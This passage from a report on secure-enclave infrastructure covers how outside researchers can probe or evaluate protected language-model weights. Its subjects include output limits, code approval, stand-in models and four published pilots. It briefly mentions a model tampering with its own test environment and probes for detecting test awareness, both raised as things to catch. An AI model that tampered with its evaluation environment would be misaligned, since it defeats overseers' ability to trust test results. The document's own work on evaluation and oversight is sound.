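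Debugging also uses the allowance. When a script crashes, the researcher needs the error message, and the gate has to check that output too. If 240 runs in a day each produced a 10 KB log, the logs would take 2.4 MB, nearly a quarter of the total. The gate could restrict messages to the error type and line number, but some faults would then take much longer to find.

Storing each activation in 4 bits instead of 16 also shortens the export, from 164 days to 41. But if the values lie between −8 and 8, 4 bits allow only 16 levels, spaced about 1 apart, so a difference of 0.2 between a test and an ordinary conversation would usually disappear. With 8 bits the levels are about 0.06 apart, which would preserve the difference, but the export would take 82 days. Averaging over many texts can recover some of the lost detail, but it can do the same for someone studying the weights, so the owner still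 needs a limit on the total.

An owner could have a person check each result and allow larger files after inspection. This would bring back the review queue, this time for results leaving the sandbox, and the reviewer would see the researcher's findings before anyone else. A person also can't tell by inspecting a large array of activations whether it contains extra data. Fixed rules in the measured image avoid these problems, but they apply equally to files from honest researchers and thieves.

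### When a method needs a new operation

The four operations cover a good deal of current interpretability work, but they don't include fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues count as part of white-box access, or methods that examine the weights directly. Some experiments run the model on two texts and replace activations from one run with those from the other. The steering operation could do this if it accepted a different vector for each token, but not if it added the same vector to every token.

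To use a method outside the menu, the team has to request a new operation. Somebody then writes it and adds it to the model server, which is part of the measured image, so the change goes through the full cycle of review, restart and reloading. An evaluator with a week of access could lose much of that week, and the owner would learn from the request which method the evaluator plans to use.

Letting researchers run their own code in a sandbox only postpones this problem. A script can analyse activations however the researcher likes, but it can't make the server collect a signal that the server's interface doesn't offer.

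The parties could reduce the number of requests by making the operations more general from the start. Steering could accept any vector at any token, and capture could cover intermediate values within a layer as well as its output. Each extension gives the owner more combinations to consider. The most general operation would run any function the researcher supplies on the activations during the model's computation. This would cover nearly every new method, but it would again allow unreviewed code to run inside the model.

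## Developing on a stand-in model before a frozen run

Researchers can also do exploratory work outside the enclave, using a stand-in such as an open model or synthetic data in the same format as the real data. They can edit their code freely there because the stand-in holds no secrets. When the code works, they freeze it, have that version approved, and run it once or a few times on the protected weights.

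For the study of test awareness, the steps would be:

1. The team loads an open model on its own server and develops probe.py there, with ordinary PyTorch hooks, notebooks and any packages it likes.
2. When the probe works, the team fixes the script, the test questions, the lock file and the digest of the base image.
3. The owner, or an auditor whom both sides accept, reviews this version. The owner then records the image's measurement as a reference value.
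4. After the usual attestation and key release, the enclave runs the script on the protected model, and the results leave through the exit gate.

The team can run all its quick experiments on the stand-in before its access to the protected model begins, which matters if access lasts only a week. Only the final version of the code has to wait for review.

### Requests and approvals in PySyft

PySyft, an open-source Python library from the non-profit OpenMined, organises this workflow around requests. The owner of a private dataset provides a mock version with the same structure but invented values. A researcher writes code against the mock, checks that it runs, and submits it as a request. The owner reads the code and either asks for changes or approves it. Once the code is approved, PySyft runs it on the real data and returns the result.

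A submitted request can't be changed, so a corrected script needs a new request. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) points out that PySyft doesn't track versions of a request, and that a result loses its connection to the request that produced it. After three corrections, a team could have several result files and no reliable record of which code produced each one. The sandbox log described earlier would supply that record, because it hashes each script together with its output.

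OpenMined tested the workflow with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group that hosted a private training dataset for the trial. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* explains that the evaluator wanted to know whether the data contained dangerous biological knowledge, and used three fairly harmless subjects as substitutes. The dataset had more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, and included a non-public collection from the UK's AI Safety Institute with a lot of material on the three subjects.

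The evaluator wrote a keyword search that ranks a document higher if it uses a term often and few other documents use that term. The evaluator tested the search on mock data and submitted it to EleutherAI, which reviewed it and ran it on the real documents. The search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected them and released only a summary.

| Search term | Documents returned | Precision | Recall |
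|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found. Nearly nine in ten of the RSV results were false alarms, and the influenza search missed 43% of the relevant documents. The project could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant. In a real evaluation nobody would know this, so the evaluator couldn't tell a poor search from a clean dataset. OpenMined concluded that evaluators have to measure how well a method works before they submit it. Mock data that only copies the format doesn't allow this measurement, so the evaluator needs a realistic stand-in with known answers.

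The trial covered training data, and OpenMined left activations, gradients and weights to future work. The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved code on the promised data. An enclave can supply evidence that it did, and Trask and colleagues have since run PySyft inside one. In their version, each side can upload a mock of its secret asset for the other to test against. If the model has a standard interface, the owner can name it instead of uploading a mock.

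*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* describes interviews and workshops that a designer at OpenMined held between 2021 and 2023 with likely users of such a system, drawn from AI labs, NGOs, policy advisers and academics. One prototype gave evaluators a workspace to list the dependencies they would have to upload to the enclave, and a menu option to run code on mock data first. The designer says this helped streamline submission and review but gives no timings or counts of failed runs. Most of the friction came from the overhead of governance, unclear rules on how policies would be enforced, and difficulty understanding what the enclave's security guarantees meant.

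### Dummy data and real health records

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on the GP records of more than 99% of England's population, has used a similar workflow on a far larger scale. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) describe the workflow in *OpenSAFELY*. A researcher writes a query that defines the patients and variables to study, and the platform generates dummy data with the structure that the real query would return. The researcher develops the analysis on the dummy data, using the same container images used on the real records. GitHub can rerun the whole analysis after each edit, which catches many errors early.

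The researcher then submits the code through a website that publicly logs every run. The platform runs the code on the real records and lets the researcher view tables and graphs, but never individual records, inside a secure environment. Somebody checks each output by hand before it leaves that environment. Many outputs never leave, according to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that runs the platform.

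OpenSAFELY puts the human check in a different place from PySyft. It approves a project and later inspects its results, while the code runs automatically in between. This works better for health research, where a reviewer can see whether a table describes too few patients, than for large arrays of activations. OpenSAFELY also requires researchers to publish their code within 12 months of running it on real data, which an evaluator with secret test questions couldn't accept.

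Researchers at 11 organisations had published 59 papers using the platform by January 2024, and Royal Anniversary Trust's *University of Oxford* puts the total number of projects at more than 200. The platform accepted only COVID-19 research until February 2026. OpenSAFELY (2026) reported in January that over 80% of GP practices had agreed to activate the wider service, so many of the people who hold the data trust the arrangement. Joining takes time and money, though. Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) gives a price of £25,000 per project and sets a 31 May deadline for decisions on applications received by 30 April.

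Dummy data have limits that would also apply to a stand-in model. OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* warns that dummy data are often cleaner than real records, which may contain impossible dates or missing values. They also don't reproduce real patterns, such as which illnesses occur together. Nab and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't use dummy data to judge whether a study is feasible, and that working without the real data may make problems harder and slower to solve.

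### What carries over from one model to another

The workflow suits a fixed benchmark. The questions and scoring rules stay the same whichever model answers them, so a team can debug the scorer on an open model. The protected model may still format its answers in ways the scorer doesn't expect, but the team can often fix this by rescoring the saved answers, if the model's owner releases them. Freezing also makes the result more credible, because the team can't adjust the test after seeing the score.

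Interpretability research depends much more on the particular model, and even a script's settings may not carry over to another one. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) took activations at about 44% of the depth of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which was layer 14 of 32 in the first two and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. The average within-class variance of the activations was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a constant tuned on one would be useless on the other. They also had to steer Gemma with a tenth of the strength they used on the other models, even though they already scaled each push to the size of the activations.

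Directions transfer better than raw settings, but only with some help. The two models' activations have different sizes and arrangements, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between them:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text. A steering vector v from model A becomes Mv in model B. A probe's weights read activations instead of changing them, so they go through the transpose of a second map, fitted from B to A.

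Sadeghi and Becker measured each probe by the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 50% is guessing. The models' own probes for truthfulness and sentiment reached 96% to 98%. Transferred probes reached roughly 87% to 94%, keeping 81% to 91% of the margin above 50%. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and did worse than the transferred probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had fixed beforehand, so they call the difference a tendency.

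Transfer within one model family isn't perfect either. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. The vectors, which change the language of the answer, worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Their transferred probes, tested on two small Pythia models, were about as accurate as new ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors mostly had similar effects after being moved between models of different sizes within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families.

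Sparse autoencoders are harder to transfer between models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to interpret each feature. Chen and colleagues found that transferred autoencoders were clearly worse than those trained on the target model, leaving 21% to 42% of the variation in the larger Gemma model's activations unexplained. In the Pythia models, however, starting from a transferred autoencoder cut the computation needed to train a new one by 30% to 50%.

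The features may not be stable even within one model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that different random starting values can produce different sets of features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids this by training a single autoencoder for several models, with an adapter for each. Among 590 candidate features, the texts that most strongly activated a feature in two models typically overlapped by 57% (shared texts divided by all texts in either set). A script that refers to a feature by number could therefore select something rather different in the protected model.

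All of these transfers also need activations from the target model. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts to fit each map. A team would first have to run the protected model on the same texts, so it couldn't finish the transfer with the stand-in alone. The map should stay inside the enclave. A map between two layers of 4,096 values each has about 17 million numbers, or 34 MB at 16 bits per number, which is more than three days of the earlier 10 MB daily allowance.

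For probes, the team can usually avoid transferring anything by freezing the training script and the labelled texts instead of the finished probe, then training a new probe inside the enclave. Sadeghi and Becker's results support this, since one procedure gave good probes in all three models. In each model, probes at their chosen depth also scored within 0.4 percentage points of those at the best layer, on average across the concepts they tested. The script should therefore give the layer as a fraction of depth and set its constants relative to the model's own activations.

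Steering needs more adjustment on the target model, because the best direction varied with the concept, the layer and the texts. These experiments also used familiar concepts and open models with at most 12 billion parameters. An open model may not detect that it is being tested, so the team may have nothing to train its probe on until it reaches the protected model.

### Several approved rounds

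A team can freeze its code more than once, alternating between the two environments. In the first round, the script might train a probe at every tenth of the model's depth and return only the accuracies, which are a few bytes. The team then studies the results, reworks its method on the stand-in and submits a second version. At four hours per review, a week of access allows about five rounds.

As with the earlier loop over eight layers, the team can save rounds by planning ahead. For example, the script can pick the most accurate layer and run the steering experiment there. If Monday's run gives a surprising result, though, the team still can't follow up until Tuesday, whereas in a sandbox they could do so within minutes.

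If access ends early, a team may get only one round of testing. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a language-model system tested on patient records in a secure environment. The researchers lost access to the data less than a month after finalizing the system, so they could report where it failed but had no time to use those findings to improve it.

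### When the frozen run crashes

Research code often fails on a new machine. Nab and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 research projects in which 74% of R files failed when someone else ran them, and 56% still failed after basic repairs. A pinned image removes many causes of failure, such as missing libraries, but it can't remove differences between the stand-in and the protected model.

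The researcher needs the error message, but the owner may not want to release it. OpenSAFELY has had to resolve the same conflict. Its *Log File Security Policy* forbids code that prints rows of real data and normally keeps logs inside the secure environment, where researchers see only the last 10 KB. According to OpenSAFELY's *Truncated viewing of log files* (2025), this limit reduces the already small risk from accidentally printed patient data. Staff can open the full log in exceptional cases. One public OpenSAFELY record of a failed job gives the error only as "nonzero_exit", meaning the program stopped with some kind of error.

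A weight owner has reason to be stricter, because a common crash reveals part of the architecture. If the team applies a probe built for 4,096 values to a layer with a different number, PyTorch stops and prints both sizes. To keep the layer's size secret, the owner would have to hide this message, and the team would have to guess what went wrong. In the earlier example, each guess requires another review and most of a working day, so two wrong guesses would use up two-fifths of a week's access.

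The parties can prevent much of this by running the frozen image in the enclave on the open model before the key service releases the weight key. Nothing secret is in the machine at that point, so the gate can release complete error messages, and the team can fix problems with drivers, memory or packages. The owner can also supply a mock model with random weights and a false layer width, which would expose any place where the script assumes a particular size. The mock model can't show whether the method works, because a probe trained on random activations finds nothing.

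For faults that appear only with the real weights, the script can number its stages and return the number of the one that failed. One byte can distinguish 255 failures, so the team learns far more than it would from a bare crash report and uses almost none of the output allowance. The script should also save each layer's result as it finishes, so that a crash at the eighth layer doesn't lose the first seven.

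## What enclave pilots have run so far

Four groups have published accounts of running a language model in an enclave so that outsiders could evaluate or study it. Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and OpenMined ran a pilot in 2024, and a team at the University of Cambridge built a prototype in 2025. In 2026, Pour Demain ran an interpretability library on an enclave platform from the company Tinfoil, and Google DeepMind let two outside institutes test one of its proprietary models.

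| | Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined | University of Cambridge | Google DeepMind and partners | Pour Demain and Tinfoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GLM-5.1 |
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP with an H100 | AWS Nitro, no GPU | Intel TDX with one H100 | Eight H200s |
| Real secrets involved | None | None | Weights and test prompts | None |
| Code brought | A short inference script | Three benchmarks | Evaluation code for private prompts | The vllm-lens library |
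| Who approved it | Both organisations, on a call | No second organisation took part | Both parties | Not reported |
| What the team measured | Time to agree and run | Cost, speed and scores | Nothing beyond a completed run | Slowdown |
| Changes to the code | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 pilot. GPT-2, a small, old open model, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for UK AISI's confidential tests. The organisers wanted to test whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, so GPT-2's answers didn't matter.

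Each organisation ran its own PySyft server, which held its asset and a mock version of it. A third copy of PySyft ran in a confidential container on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both organisations had to change their firewall rules before the three machines could communicate.

A researcher from either side could write Python code against the mocks and import any package. The researcher submitted the code with policies on its inputs, outputs and execution. Staff at both organisations separately reviewed the code and policies and signed the code. They could check the enclave through attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. The enclave then received the real assets, ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

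The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time writing the computation together and approving it.

This was close to the easiest possible case, because the script only ran an open model on five rows and every approver was already on the call. If each new version took as long to approve, it would add about 27 minutes to the 20-minute cycle in the earlier example, and a team would complete ten cycles instead of 24 in an eight-hour day. A small revision should take less time, since the participants spent part of the call writing the code. But reviewers from both organisations would have to be available all day.

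Trask and colleagues also planned to assess how long each organisation needed to get permission to take part, but they give a figure only for the call. They describe a single computation and don't mention anyone revising it after seeing the result.

The pilot left several gaps. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a real owner would want to hide. One remedy the team was working on is deferred execution, in which the researcher's code describes a series of operations and a server holding the model runs them. The team suggests building this on NNsight, a library for studying models' internals, so that it could also be used for interpretability work. Larger models would need clusters of GPUs, and the timing of messages between those GPUs might reveal something about the model. Participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and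 asked for something as simple as the padlock browsers show for secure websites.

### Benchmarks without a GPU

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype designed to prove which model and which test produced a published score. It uses AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated machines that Amazon's cloud creates from part of a virtual machine's processor and memory.

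The enclave boots from a public image. After attestation, the model provider sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted audit code and test data. The enclave runs the audit code in a sandbox and publishes the result with a signed statement containing hashes of the model, the code and the data. Someone who later uses the model as a service can check that it has the same hash as the audited one.

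The audit code is loaded after the enclave boots, so it isn't part of the image. If the auditor changes one line, the signed statement contains a new hash, but the enclave's measurement stays the same. The enclave is therefore a measured sandbox, and a weight owner wouldn't have to update any reference value after an edit to the audit code.

The protocol would need changes before it suited exploratory research. The enclave shuts down after each audit, so the model has to be loaded again for every new version of the code. Copying an 8-billion-parameter model into the enclave took up to two minutes, and a frontier model would take much longer on this hardware. The audit also returns only one combined result, which is enough for a benchmark but not enough to work out why a probe failed.

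Another reason for the weight owner to hesitate is that a dishonest auditor could put part of the weights in the result. Under the protocol, the auditor agrees the code with a regulator without showing it to the model provider, and the published steps don't include a check on the result before it leaves the enclave. An owner would want to add one.

Amazon both makes the Nitro hardware and operates the machine, so the owner also has to trust the cloud company. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, which lets each party choose which maker's attestation to trust. Using several makers strengthens the evidence for the score but weakens confidentiality, because one broken enclave would be enough to leak the weights.

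The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summarization), and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). The same tests also ran on ordinary processors and on an L40S, an NVIDIA GPU without enclave protection, which ran the uncompressed model.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 8 cores | GPU |
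|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary four-core machine, although it was only 10% slower. Most of the difference arose because the team had to rent an eight-core machine to give the enclave four cores. The paper's introduction gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this is the ratio of the ordinary four-core machine's cost to the GPU's. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

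Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between the GPU and processor scores to compression and a shorter context, and the smaller differences among the processor runs to random sampling. The GPU's better scores therefore don't show that enclaves make models less accurate.

A typical XSum summary was 38 tokens long, so 500 of them would take nearly three hours in the enclave and about a minute and a half on the GPU. At that speed, an auditor who noticed a badly worded prompt could rerun the test only two or three times a day. The team chose its model settings through "local experimentation" and tested different levels of compression outside the enclave, which was easy because the model was open. This resembles the stand-in workflow, but the paper doesn't say how many versions of the code the team tried.

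### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts

Google DeepMind's pilot put real weights and real test questions in the same enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* and said it was meant to keep test questions out of reach of model developers. Trask and colleagues describe the pilot in more detail in a joint technical report, where they cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

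According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI ran its test first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

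The model ran in Confidential Space on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, using Google's serving software. Google streamed in the uncompressed weights when the machine started, so readers of the technical report can infer that the weights probably fit in 80 gigabytes. The size of the weights can itself be sensitive, so the owner of a more closely guarded model might not want to publish what hardware the model ran on.

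The procedure was PySyft's approval cycle with two owners instead of one. The party that starts and pays for the enclave gains no power over the other party except the ability to switch the enclave off.

AVERI held the keys to its prompts and the model's outputs, and its staff graded the outputs. The grading therefore probably took place outside the enclave, so the approved code would only have had to send prompts and collect answers. AVERI could then have changed its grading rules as often as it liked without asking Google. This works for a benchmark because the evaluator can take the model's text answers out of the enclave, but a study of activations would work this way only if the owner agreed to let the activations out too.

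The pilot's main result is that two outside institutes completed an evaluation in an enclave. The technical report and the two announcements omit the scores, the number of prompts, the running time, the number of code versions submitted and the wait for approval. Trask and colleagues call legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck but give no figures for either. They put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article instead of measuring it in the pilot.

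The technical report supports a weaker claim than Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google can't see the evaluators' prompts. From AVERI's point of view, the party most likely to misuse the prompts was Google, which also ran the cloud. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's inference code. Nobody outside Google can rebuild the exact operating-system image for Confidential Space, because each build uses private signing keys. Wilde and colleagues met the same kind of obstacle with Secret Network. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report.

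Trask and colleagues describe an ideal version in which anyone can rebuild every layer above the chip maker's firmware, and each party checks the evidence without relying on a central service. They acknowledge that the pilot fell short on both points. The arrangement still protects well against accidents, such as prompts reaching a training set through ordinary server logs, but AVERI had to rely partly on Google's honesty for protection against deliberate misuse by Google.

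Google also risked less than an owner who sends weights to someone else's machine. The weights stayed in Google's own cloud, under its own operating-system image, and Google had approved the outside code that ran beside them. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether an owner would accept the same evidence from a machine run by a research institute or a rival cloud company.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could one day catch a model that tampers with its own test environment, because the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. Launch measurements don't change after boot, so this would require a program that keeps measuring the files while the model runs. A program that halted the machine after any change would also halt it whenever a researcher edited a script.

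### Interpretability hooks on eight GPUs

Pour Demain's test is the only one of the four in which researchers read a model's activations. They ran UK AISI's vllm-lens library on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, and measured how much confidential mode slowed it down. McCann-Sayles and Verma reported the results in June 2026 on the website of Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform that Pour Demain used. Tinfoil has an interest in showing that the platform is fast enough, but some of the figures are unflattering.

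| Configuration | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Added time | Added time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in step-by-step mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vLLM with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The timings in seconds appear to come from another model, but McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name it or say what task they timed. They describe the overhead on GLM-5.1 as 33% to 38%, but the only figure they label as GLM-5.1's with vllm-lens attached is 33.4%.

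The slowdown occurs because hooks change the traffic between the processor and the GPU. The processor has to send the GPU an instruction for each operation, and generating one token takes hundreds of operations. vLLM normally avoids most of this traffic with CUDA Graphs, a feature that records the whole sequence of operations once and lets the processor replay it with one instruction per token.

Hooks are Python code that runs on the CPU. When the GPU replays recorded operations, it doesn't return to Python, so the hooks never run. vllm-lens therefore turns the recordings off and runs vLLM in eager mode, in which the CPU has to send each operation to the GPU separately.

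Hooks are slower than recordings on any machine, and confidential mode widens the gap. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in this mode, but encryption slows each exchange with the processor. If a token needs n exchanges and encryption adds a time c to each, confidential mode adds roughly n × c per token. Recordings keep n small, while hooks raise it into the hundreds.

The timings fit this explanation. Confidential mode added 0.049 seconds to ordinary vLLM and 0.525 seconds to the step-by-step version, nearly eleven times as much. The percentage overhead rose only threefold, because the step-by-step version was already much slower. The hooks added very little time. With confidential mode off, the version with vllm-lens was slightly faster than plain step-by-step vLLM, which suggests that differences of a percent or so are noise.

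Switching off the recordings slowed the model 3.6-fold even without confidential mode, so a researcher who uses these hooks already accepts the larger slowdown on an ordinary GPU. Running the same work in an enclave adds about a third to the running time. In the earlier example, a two-minute run would take about 2 minutes 40 seconds, and 180 runs would fit in a working day instead of 240. That loss is modest compared with a four-hour wait for a reviewer.

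McCann-Sayles and Verma propose, as future work, keeping only the hooked layers in step-by-step mode and replaying recordings for the others. This should help a researcher who reads one layer out of 80, but not one who captures every layer at once.

The figures also show that some earlier expectations were too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Schnabl and colleagues thought GPU enclaves might reduce the overhead of an audit to about fivefold, and noted in 2025 that the technology didn't support several GPUs at once. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of under 5%, which is too low for work with hooks, and even ordinary vLLM slightly exceeded it in Pour Demain's tests.

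The test involved no secret weights. Pour Demain also demonstrated the access-control layer of Tlaie's design, but McCann-Sayles and Verma don't describe anyone reviewing or approving code. They don't say whether the researchers wrote their own hooks or only used those that vllm-lens provides, or how often the code changed. The test measured speed, so they report no findings about GLM-5.1's behaviour.

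### The gaps from 2024, two years later

Google's and Pour Demain's pilots closed some of the gaps that Trask and colleagues listed in 2024.

| Gap in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Both assets were public | Google's pilot used proprietary weights and unreleased prompts |
| The researcher could see the architecture | Google kept some code hidden, but without the planned check on what it could do |
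| The model was tiny | GLM-5.1 ran on eight GPUs, and clusters of many machines remain a plan |
| People needed half an hour to agree on one computation | Legal agreements and code review are still the main bottleneck |
| Participants saw too much technical detail | A simple padlock-style signal is still a goal |

NIST's *Announcement* (2026), released on 27 March, reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has signed a research agreement with OpenMined. The two organizations will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI when the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential. NIST gives measuring AI's effect on workers' productivity as an example, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't name a model, hardware or a date for a pilot, and it doesn't mention access to activations.

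CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI worked with the centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop it was essential that no model had seen the questions. A double-blind evaluation would help keep them unseen, although FedScoop doesn't report any plan to run DualChem in an enclave.

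Trask and colleagues mention that MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for testing medical AI on data that hospitals won't share, has also evaluated encrypted imaging models in Confidential Space. These evaluations again ran finished models through a fixed test.

### Revising code after seeing results

None of the four accounts describes a researcher changing code in response to a result from the enclave and then running the new version. This may still have happened, since the teams must have fixed bugs along the way and the 2024 group wrote its script together during the call. But nobody reported the number of versions, the wait for each approval or the number of failed runs. The 28-minute call is the only published measure of how long two organisations take to approve code for an enclave, and it covers one script.

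Three of the pilots ran fixed benchmarks, which suit frozen code. They also kept most of the work that was likely to change away from the protected model. In the 2024 pilot the researcher could experiment on mock assets, the Cambridge team tuned its settings on an ordinary machine, and AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves.

Pour Demain's test came closer to exploratory research because vllm-lens is a general tool. A researcher who wants to look at layer 15 instead of 14 shouldn't need a new version of the library. However, the published results cover only the tool's speed. They don't include an experiment in which one capture led to the next, or a case where the researchers needed something the library didn't offer.

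The missing data would be easy to record. The 2024 system already kept a log of every action for both organisations to inspect, and PySyft handles each submission and approval in the double-blind procedure. A future pilot could publish the time of each submission, approval and run without revealing any prompts. For an interpretability project, it would also help to know how many requests the owner refused and how often the team gave up on an idea because approval would have taken too long.
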